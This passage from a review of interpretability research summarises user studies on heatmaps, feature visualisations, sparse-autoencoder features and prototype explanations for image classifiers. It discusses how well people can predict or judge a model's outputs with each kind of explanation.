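With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so most of the variation in those two groups was probably luck. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the model, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

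Only the group with fully correct heatmaps got reliably above chance during the practice questions, and it did so early, by the seventh curve.

More than half of the people who saw correct heatmaps still failed to identify the pattern the model used. They had to notice for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. When asked what the pattern was, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured regions, so some apparently never looked at the curve.

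People who predicted the model's output accurately did not always describe the model correctly. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 correctly named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 said they had found no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to state the rule, which is hard to do for an abstract curve. Others may have held a wrong theory that happened to give accurate predictions. One open-ended question at the end of a study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

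With 85 per cent overlap, it was more common for people to describe the rule correctly but predict poorly. Seventeen people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them got at least 16 predictions right, compared with 12 of the 14 who described it correctly in the fully correct group. This is possibly because the heatmap stayed on screen during the test. People may still learn from a slightly shifted heatmap that peaks matter, but the shift can make it harder to judge which peak is marked on a particular curve. The experiment measures both skills at once. It could not test people without the heatmaps, because the decisive peak would be nearly invisible.

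Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell less steeply than their scores. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the model worked, compared with 40 and 37 per cent in the two groups that scored close to chance. In the fully correct group, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 for the five rating questions). In the other groups, most of these correlations were near zero.

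Every group saw a heatmap, so the study had no comparison group without one. It shows that an accurate heatmap is better than an inaccurate one, but not whether a heatmap with 55 per cent overlap is useless or draws people away from the right place.

### A heatmap made to be as helpful as possible

If inaccurate heatmaps were the main obstacle to understanding, people should do well with an ideal one. Im and colleagues' study came close to testing this with an oracle, although the oracle signalled the correct response rather than reproducing what the network had computed. Its results therefore give a rough upper limit on how much any heatmap could help with the study's two tasks.

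In the model-selection task, participants chose between two detectors. One was trained on photographs of buses and trains. The other was trained on cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains, so it was really a car detector. The oracle highlighted a vehicle when a detector reported a bus or train, and some other object when it did not. In the counterfactual-simulation task, which used blurred images, the oracle highlighted the vehicle when the detector had found one, and coloured random parts of the image when it had not.

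No kind of heatmap produced a significant gain on either task, not even the oracle when it stayed on screen during the test. People who saw the oracle only while learning were right 72.2 per cent of the time in model selection, about four points above the group without heatmaps. In counterfactual simulation, they were right 54.2 per cent of the time, about three points below that group.

The study had only 43 participants in seven conditions, about six in each, and the SmoothGrad results show how unstable scores from such small groups are. In model selection, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps only while learning scored 80.0 per cent, the highest of any group, while those who also had them during the test scored 48.9 per cent, the lowest. Neither score differed significantly from the baseline after correction for six comparisons.

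Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people to describe the models more accurately, but the evidence comes from one task and one kind of heatmap. In model selection, 5 of the 12 people who saw the oracle (41.7 per cent) mentioned that one detector falsely reported cars, compared with 1 of 6 without heatmaps (16.7 per cent) and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM (12.5 per cent). In counterfactual simulation the order was reversed, and only a third of the oracle group mentioned the pattern in the negative answers that most people without heatmaps had noticed.

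The participants' comments suggest that they had trouble interpreting the heatmaps even when the rules were simple. One person who had seen the oracle concluded that a detector responded to "long horizontal smears". All the participants had some experience with machine learning, so lay people would probably not have found the heatmaps easier to read.

### Computed scores and people's results

With real networks, researchers cannot set a heatmap's accuracy, so they estimate it with a computed metric. Besides Deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, they use Insertion, which adds those pixels back to a blurred image and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises. Localisation metrics measure how much of the heatmap lies within a hand-drawn box around the object.

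Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods on such metrics, on people's performance and on people's ratings. For each of 12 classes of photographs, the 166 participants looked at three photographs with heatmaps, estimated the percentage of that class the model would get right, and predicted whether it would be right about each of six further photographs. For each method, the table shows how far participants' estimates were from the model's actual accuracy, how often their predictions were wrong, and on how many of seven computed metrics the method scored best.

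| Heatmap | Average error of the estimates | Wrong predictions | Metrics on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 |

Guided backpropagation did best on most of the metrics, but people gave significantly better estimates with Grad-CAM. Their predictions for single photographs were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME, but not significantly better than with guided backpropagation. Participants rated their satisfaction and trust about equally for all three methods.

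The differences in performance were small, and how the heatmaps were displayed may explain part of them. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and guided backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it. All participants could see the original image directly above the heatmap, but the LIME and guided backpropagation groups had to combine the two themselves.

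The researchers also tested whether, within each method, people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps scored better. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of these, better scores went with *worse* estimates. Deletion and the localisation metric did best. For each, better scores went with better estimates in two of the three methods.

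The associations, both encouraging and puzzling, don't deserve much weight. The study used only 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 different values per method, however many people took part. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to judge, so a few difficult classes whose heatmaps happened to score well could produce a significant association in the wrong direction.

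Other studies have mostly found weak relationships. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. They compared three localisation metrics with people's accuracy on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM on everyday ImageNet photographs, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the scores accounted for at most 5 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second heatmap method on both sets of photographs. People often decided correctly even when the heatmap largely missed the object, presumably because they could recognise it themselves.

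These correlations would have been low even if heatmap quality mattered a lot. On average, only about two people judged each combination of photograph and heatmap, so the accuracy recorded for any one photograph depended heavily on chance. Localisation is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. If a classifier relies on the snow behind a wolf, a faithful heatmap should highlight the snow, and it will score poorly on localisation because it misses the wolf.

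According to Kares and colleagues, the *HIVE* experiments also found that localisation metrics do not indicate how well people can use heatmaps to judge a model's predictions. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues gave a broader reason for not relying on computed metrics: most apply only to heatmaps and so cannot compare a heatmap with a prototype explanation.

Colin and colleagues used metrics that are closer to faithfulness. They compared the Deletion scores of six heatmap methods with how much each method helped people predict a classifier's output. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best Deletion scores. Two other faithfulness metrics, Insertion and µFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. Simplicity was a somewhat better predictor on the husky and wolf task, where the simplest heatmaps were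 the most useful, but the leaf task showed no clear pattern.

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) and *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) also report that computed metrics ranked explanation methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the explanations were to people.

Faithful heatmaps could help people greatly even if faithfulness metrics fail to predict human performance, because the metrics may measure faithfulness poorly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a plainly wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM that can outscore leading methods on existing metrics. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that the results of deletion-style metrics depend on how much of the image the researcher alters at a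 time, what replaces it, and whether the researcher tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the true one.

Baer and colleagues point out another weakness in comparisons between methods. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient differ in faithfulness, but also in how coarse, noisy and complicated their heatmaps look, so if people do better with one of them, any of these properties could explain it. The differences in faithfulness scores between methods are also often small. The evidence from the shifted-heatmap experiment that accuracy matters is therefore stronger than the evidence from the correlations that it does not.

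### From curves to photographs

That experiment used curves, but most heatmaps that people see lie over photographs. If a heatmap is centred slightly to one side of a fox's head, most people will assume it marks the head. An unfamiliar curve has no recognisable objects, so viewers can't tell where a shifted heatmap should be. A moderate shift may therefore do less harm on a photograph than the 8 to 15 points that Baer and colleagues measured.

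Other errors could do more harm on photographs. If a heatmap highlighted the animal when the classifier in fact relied on the background, it would look sensible and viewers would have no reason to doubt it. Baer and colleagues tested only shifts to a neighbouring stretch of the curve, so we can learn little from their figures about errors that match what people already expect. They cite an experiment in which people classified birds with a model's help and did worse when its explanations were wrong, especially if they were not bird experts. This suggests that bad explanations can also mislead people about images, but the experiment measured people's decisions, not their understanding of the model.

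The experiment's percentages do not transfer to real networks either. Deletion and Insertion do not measure overlap with a known region, and for a real network the correct region is unknown. A developer cannot tell whether a Grad-CAM heatmap of a fox corresponds to 85 or 70 per cent in the experiment, and so cannot use the results to decide whether a small improvement in a faithfulness score is worth having.

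The finding most likely to carry over is that viewers given a correct heatmap still have to work out the model's rule from the highlighted region. Fewer than half of the participants became good at predicting the model, even though they had very few possible rules to choose between, received feedback on 20 examples, and knew that the heatmap was there to show what mattered. Working out the rule is usually harder with photographs, where a highlighted region has many properties that could matter, and a more faithful heatmap would not make it any easier.

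## Predicting what activates a unit inside the network

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to excite one unit in a network. It is meant to explain only that unit, one of thousands, whereas a heatmap is meant to explain the model's output. Studies usually test a feature visualisation by asking whether people who have seen it can tell which photographs will excite the unit. This is a form of forward simulation, but people predict the unit's activation instead of the model's answer, so they can do well without knowing what the model will output.

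### Matching photographs to a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier that much feature visualisation research relies on. Each unit was a channel, and its activation was averaged over all positions in the image.

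On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it very little. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's activation range. Participants clicked on the photograph they thought activated the unit more, rated their confidence on a three-point scale, and then learned whether they were right. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

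Some reference images were synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Others were ImageNet photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with natural ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with natural images than with synthetic ones.

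A second experiment, with 23 people, compared lay participants with experts, who knew about this type of network or about feature visualisation. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both did better with natural images than with synthetic ones. With so few people, only a large difference would have been significant, so experts may still have a modest advantage. But the result counts against the idea that synthetic images are less helpful only because untrained people cannot interpret them.

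Participants in the second experiment were right 91 per cent of the time with nine natural images from each extreme, almost the same as before, but only 72 per cent with synthetic ones. With a single reference image, the format many publications use for feature visualisations, they scored 73 per cent with natural images and 64 per cent with synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues also compared units that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable with randomly chosen ones, and found a small difference that was not significant.

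One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural photographs are the right test because people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on them. That is reasonable, but the test doesn't show what participants learned. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs will correctly pick the new photograph with a dog in it without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the grass. Synthetic images are supposed to avoid this problem by isolating the feature.

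### Covering part of a photograph

The same research group designed a second task to test that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different place. In one copy they put the square where it reduced the unit's activation the most, and in the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing was again right 50 per cent of the time.

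Both copies show the same dog on the same grass, so matching the general subject of the reference images no longer helps. Participants have to work out which part of the photograph the unit depends on and predict what happens when that part disappears. Predicting the effect of an intervention is a better test of causal understanding than the original task, which participants can solve by knowing what tends to accompany a strong response.

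The experiment involved 323 Mechanical Turk workers. After checks for attention and effort, the analysis included 50 workers in each of five groups. Each person answered 18 main questions about units from nine layers of GoogLeNet. The table compares the results with those of the original task.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
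| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| Natural and synthetic together | not tested | 66–67% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | not tested | 66–67% |

People who saw no reference images still scored 60 per cent because the photographs contain clues. A square over the main object usually affects the unit more than one over the sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. The fair baseline for the reference images is therefore 60 per cent. People who saw any of the four kinds scored significantly higher than that, but only by six to eight points, and the kinds did not differ significantly from one another. The margins of error were three to five points, so synthetic images could have a small advantage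 that the study did not detect.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher on the same questions. Some units were easy, such as one that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but for most units people scored at or just above chance. Scores tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the unit.

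The square was always 90 pixels wide, large enough to cover several features at once. If a synthetic image helped someone see that a unit responds to an eye and not to a whole face, the experiment would miss this benefit when the square hid most of the face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit on precision. Their study gives no evidence that synthetic images convey causes better than photographs do, but it tested only fairly coarse distinctions.

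### Clearer synthetic images

Both experiments used a visualisation method from 2017, so their results might not hold for better methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the older method gives poor results on newer networks because fine, high-frequency patterns dominate the image. The paper's method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, which determine how the waves line up.

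The researchers tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for analysis. One group saw no visualisations, one saw images from the older method, one saw plain MACO images, and one saw MACO images with the less important regions faded out. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of three networks. Guessing would again be right half the time.

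People who saw plain MACO images had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly as people who saw no visualisations, and those who saw the faded version had twice the odds. Someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without visualisations would be right about 79 per cent of the time with the plain images and 75 per cent with the faded ones. Both versions did significantly better than the older method, which did not differ significantly from no visualisations. People found the vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, the hardest to predict.

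These results are more encouraging than those of 2021, but the units were of a different kind. Each was the output-layer score for one class, such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. A participant who recognises a peacock in the synthetic image only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. A photograph of a peacock or the word "peacock" might work just as well, but the study tested neither. It shows that MACO's images are more informative than the older ones for this task, but not that they work better than simple alternatives or help with units in the middle of a network, many of which have no obvious name.

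Fel and colleagues also had to change where the squares went. In a pilot with 42 people, they followed the 2021 design. Participants without visualisations were right 83 per cent of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The corresponding figure for GoogLeNet's internal units had been 60 per cent, so class units are probably much easier to guess from the photograph alone. In the main study, the researchers placed the square that had often covered background on another object or on a different part of the same one. This left more room for the visualisations to help, but the scores can't be compared with those from 2021.

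### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Even if better pictures do not make internal units easy to understand, larger networks or more training data might. A larger network has more units, so each feature may be able to have its own. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which suggests that they may rely on more familiar features.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine networks, using the original task of choosing between two photographs. The networks ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

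With natural reference images, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs scored slightly lower. Natural images helped more than synthetic ones in every network tested with both, including one trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input, for which the synthetic images were clearer than for the other networks.

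The 80 per cent accuracy comes from the easiest possible questions, in which one photograph activates the unit more than almost any other in ImageNet and the other activates it least. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme photographs. At the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th percentile.

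The researchers found no sign that the drop was an artefact of units responding to one thing at the very top of their range and to something else just below it, since activations tapered off smoothly. A simpler explanation is that people learn from the reference images what activates a unit most strongly, but little about the rest of its behaviour. This also affects how to interpret the 92 per cent in the first experiment, which used extreme photographs to find out how helpful the images could be at best.

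Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a score that needs no human raters and correlates well with the existing human results. According to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the human ranking of the networks. The researchers checked its predictions in a new experiment with people.

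Researchers could also train networks to have more interpretable units, using a score that a computer can calculate for every unit as the target. But the score only estimates how well people do one particular task. If people can do that task by matching the general subject of the photographs that activate a unit most or least, this training might produce units that are easy to match but no easier to understand.

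Other researchers are replacing people with automatic measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they mix several meanings, and checks these scores against human judgements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, covers systems in which language models write and then evaluate descriptions of units. Their designers assume that human analysis is the bottleneck.

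### Features from sparse autoencoders

The experiments so far assume that a single channel is a sensible thing to explain. It may not be, because one channel can respond to several unrelated things, and a network can spread one feature over many channels. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained on the activations of one layer. It rewrites them as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time:

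$$e \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k d_k$$

Here $e$ is the list of activations for one patch of an image, $d_k$ is the direction that represents feature $k$, and $z_k$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the $z_k$ are zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $e$ accurately from few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will mean one thing to a person, but the training doesn't require this.

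In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to name such features and predict their activations. The autoencoder turned 384 numbers per patch into 12,288 features, with at most 100 active at once. The images were photographs of birds. The researchers chose two of the features with the highest activations, one for bare branches and one for water.

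For each feature, participants saw five photographs divided into a grid of 16 cells, with each cell's activation marked as low, medium or high. They wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. Then they received ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five random ones, and marked the 160 cells themselves. Their score was the correlation between their answers and the true activations, so random answers would score about 0 and perfect ones 1.

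Most participants named the branches and the water correctly, but prediction was harder. The average correlation was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A person can name the feature "water" without knowing whether a calm, grey corner of a lake will count as medium or high. One participant wrote that the low cells of the water feature looked clearly different from the medium ones, but could not see what separated medium from high.

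A language model did the same task from written captions of the cells and scored 0.66 and 0.88. The researchers designed the study mainly to check whether this automatic score could replace human scores. Across 14 photographs, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be strong or almost absent.

The study began with 21 people, but the researchers removed five whose descriptions of both features were missing or too vague. This makes the naming results look better than they would with all 21. The remaining 16 are still enough to estimate the average scores for these two features to within about 0.08 for branches and 0.16 for water, and to show that the language model beat the average participant on these photographs.

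However, two features are too few to represent all 12,288, regardless of how many people took part. These two were probably easier than most, since the language model's average score was only 0.35 over the 200 features that the researchers examined in the same autoencoder, although it used a finer activation scale there. No group received only the words "branches" and "water", so the study cannot show how much the example photographs added.

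Studies covering more features have collected ratings rather than predictions. In *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of 200 autoencoder features and 60 ordinary channels on a five-point scale. Half of the features came from an early layer and half from a late one. For each feature or channel, participants saw the ten photographs that activated it most, with heatmaps of the regions responsible. They rated the features as far more interpretable than the channels in both layers.

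The large, random sample of features supports a general claim about this network better than two selected features could. But the claim is only about how interpretable the features seem, and even random blobs received fairly high ratings in the age-guessing study. Nobody checked whether the volunteers understood the features correctly.

The researchers also showed each autoencoder feature without heatmaps to a different group. Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer features by about half a point on average. But the comparison in the paper's chart covers only features that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of those features will have scored low by chance, and their ratings would tend to rise in a second group even if the heatmaps did nothing. The researchers also split the 38 volunteers into ten groups, so only about four people judged each version of a feature. The largest single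 gains, of 2.5 and 3 points, are therefore very uncertain.

Ratings have the same limitation in the newest work on synthetic images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot study of 100 random autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models saw four synthetic images per feature, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. Both the people and the AI models gave higher ratings to EnergyDPS, the paper's new method, than to MACO. The pilot did not ask raters to predict activations, and raters who agree that a set of images shows feathers may still be wrong about what activates the feature.

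### From a unit to the model's output

Even perfect predictions of a unit's activation would leave most of the model unexplained. A unit's effect on the output depends on later layers, which combine its activation with those of many other units. Someone who knows that a channel responds to fur cannot tell whether the model will answer "terrier" or "fox", or whether the channel affects the answer at all. Borowski and colleagues cite research from 2018 suggesting that units with easily understood features matter less to the network.

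The class units in the MACO study are a partial exception because they are the model's output scores. But a participant who correctly predicts that covering a peacock's head will lower the "peacock" score has not predicted whether "peacock" will still be the top answer, because that also depends on the scores of the other classes.

FaCT supplies some of the missing information. Its autoencoder is part of the classifier, and each class score is the sum of contributions from individual features. In one example, the model mistakes a photograph of basketball for volleyball. Features for a ball, jerseys and limbs add to both scores, while other features add to only one. A person with this breakdown could, in principle, work out which features caused the mistake and predict when it would happen again. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not test whether people can do this. Their volunteers only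 rated how interpretable each feature was.

*CRAFT* comes closer to such a test, because people saw concept galleries of recurring patterns from inside a classifier and then predicted its answers. The galleries did not help with the fox classifier, probably because recognising what a pattern shows is easier than working out how it will affect the model's answer for a new photograph.

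## Telling right predictions from wrong ones with heatmaps and prototypes

People who use a classifier normally see its answer and have to decide whether to believe it. A heatmap or a prototype could help them if it looked different when the model was wrong. For instance, the heatmap might highlight the background, or a bird classifier's prototype might look nothing like the bird in the photograph. Judging whether an answer is right is a different skill from forward simulation, which is predicting what the model will output, because a person may predict the output correctly without knowing whether it is true.

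### Guessing the wrong label

In an early experiment, Shen and Huang (2020) gave Mechanical Turk workers a photograph and its correct label. The workers knew that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled the photograph, and had to pick the wrong label it had chosen (*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*). The options were the classifier's answer and four random labels, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

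Some workers also saw five heatmaps of each photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation, which searches for the region of a given size that, when shown alone, best preserves the model's answer. The three regions covered 20, 40 and 50 per cent of the photograph.

People did worse at the task with heatmaps in both experiments. In the first, workers were right 81 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 73 per cent with them. Most of the 45 workers took part in both conditions, but each condition had its own 100 photographs, and one set may have been harder. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with 63 workers who saw no heatmaps and 42 who did. Accuracy was 73 per cent without heatmaps and 63 per cent with them. The heatmap group may have contained weaker workers, and the statistical test could not rule this out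 because it compared photographs and ignored differences between people. But each experiment controls for the other's weakness, and the drop was about the same size in both, so the heatmaps probably did some harm.

In the second experiment, heatmaps lowered people's accuracy from 84 to 66 per cent on the 112 photographs where the classifier had confused two things that look alike. Accuracy also fell, from 59 to 41 per cent, on 18 photographs where the classifier had relied on an association, such as labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when it didn't have one. This second drop is surprising because, in the husky and wolf task, heatmaps had worked best for revealing a model's reliance on the background. People did slightly better with heatmaps when the classifier had used only part of an object or had labelled a different object in the scene, but neither difference was significant.

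The random labels may partly explain these results. Few of them would suit any given photograph, so people could do well by picking the label that best fitted the scene, and seeing five heatmaps may have distracted them from doing so. The experiment also does not show whether people would have noticed the errors on their own.

### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In the *HIVE* experiments of 2022, Kim and colleagues did not tell participants which predictions were wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers in each, 950 people in all. Each study covered one kind of explanation and one task. They tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and prototypes from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They applied all four methods to classifiers of 200 bird species, and also applied the heatmap methods to classifiers of ImageNet photographs.

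In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with the explanation of one prediction. They said whether they thought each prediction was right and how confident they were. Five of the ten predictions were right.

Participants did not see the names of the predicted classes. With the names, they could have rejected an obviously wrong label, such as "toaster" for a photograph of a dog, without looking at the explanation. Hiding the names forced them to rely on the explanation, but it also made the task less realistic, since users of a classifier normally know what it has predicted.

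With Grad-CAM on the bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. The gap of 5.2 points measures how well they told the two apart. A person who accepted every prediction would have a gap of zero, and so on average would a person who guessed. Because half the predictions were right, the gap also determines overall accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r-w)$$

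Here $r$ is the share of right predictions that people accepted, and $w$ is the share of wrong predictions that they accepted. For Grad-CAM on birds, people's accuracy is 52.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Photographs and explanation | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
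| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points | 59.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points | 59.8% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points | 51.6% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points | 57.8% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points | 50.8% |

Each acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, so the smallest gaps may be zero. The ranking of the methods is also unreliable, because BagNet was far ahead of Grad-CAM on birds but far behind it on ImageNet.

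Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. The table shows that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the results can't establish that the explanations raised their trust.

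The researchers left out a no-explanation baseline because, with the class names hidden, its participants would have had nothing relevant to go on. Their accuracy could only have been about 50 per cent, so there was good reason not to measure it. But people with no information can still lean towards answering "right". Anyone who assumes that computer systems usually work might accept two thirds of the predictions without seeing a heatmap. That assumption would even be sensible, since the classifier behind the bird heatmaps was right on 81 per cent of its full test set.

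### Choosing among four explanations

In the distinction task, participants could not simply accept everything they were shown. They saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct class. The four classes were the model's highest-scoring ones when it was right, and its top three plus the correct class when it was wrong. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Without explanations, the four options would have been identical and participants could have done no better than guessing, so the lack of a no-explanation group matters much less here.

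When shown heatmaps, participants also said which of the four classes they thought the model had predicted. The last column of the table gives their accuracy on that question when the model was wrong.

| Photographs and explanation | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong | Found the model's answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
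| Birds, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose the correct class 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right and 26.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, when it was wrong. On the wrong predictions, they still identified the model's answer more than half the time. They were probably choosing the strongest or tidiest heatmap, which often belongs to the class the model prefers. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the four heatmaps shared one colour scale, so differences in strength were visible. Choosing the strongest heatmap tends to give the correct class only when the model is right, so the 71.2 per cent is poor evidence that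 people can catch errors with Grad-CAM.

BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly activated heatmap, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps to find its prediction. On birds, they succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, so its heatmaps for competing classes evidently look much alike.

Showing participants the photograph's true label, in a second version of the ImageNet studies, did not help either. The four heatmaps remained unnamed. When the model was right, participants' accuracy was 49.2 per cent with Grad-CAM and 34.8 per cent with BagNet, slightly lower than without the label.

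### What participants thought of the explanations

Before the task, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.7 on average, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. After the task they rated it at 3.8, and after learning their score they lowered it to 3.5. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote that they had expected to do worse.

After participants learned how little the explanations had helped them, Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for participants to prefer it to the one they had just used. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

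The figures may overstate what people would give up for an explanation. In the main agreement studies, the models' accuracies ranged from 66.7 to 81.7 per cent, and the extra accuracy people demanded for high-risk uses ranged from 5.1 to 17.5 points. Yet each model's accuracy plus the extra demanded came to between 84 and 89 per cent. Many participants may have named an accuracy they considered safe enough, which would make explanations seem most valuable when they came with the weakest model.

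### Whether prototypes look alike to people

ProtoPNet had the largest gap on birds in the agreement task, but participants saw a much simplified version. They were shown the pairs of matching patches in shuffled order, without the activation maps, scores or weights, and only for one or four of the 200 species. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps through a tree of 511 nodes to make a prediction, but participants in the distinction task made only the last two decisions themselves.

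These changes made the studies manageable, though the ProtoPNet studies still took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM ones. But the changes also removed information that might have helped people spot doubtful predictions, such as a low total score.

Poor understanding of decision trees does not explain ProtoTree's low results. Participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the practice questions about a simple tree for classifying fruit. In another version of the agreement study, participants marked the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8 per cent, not significantly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

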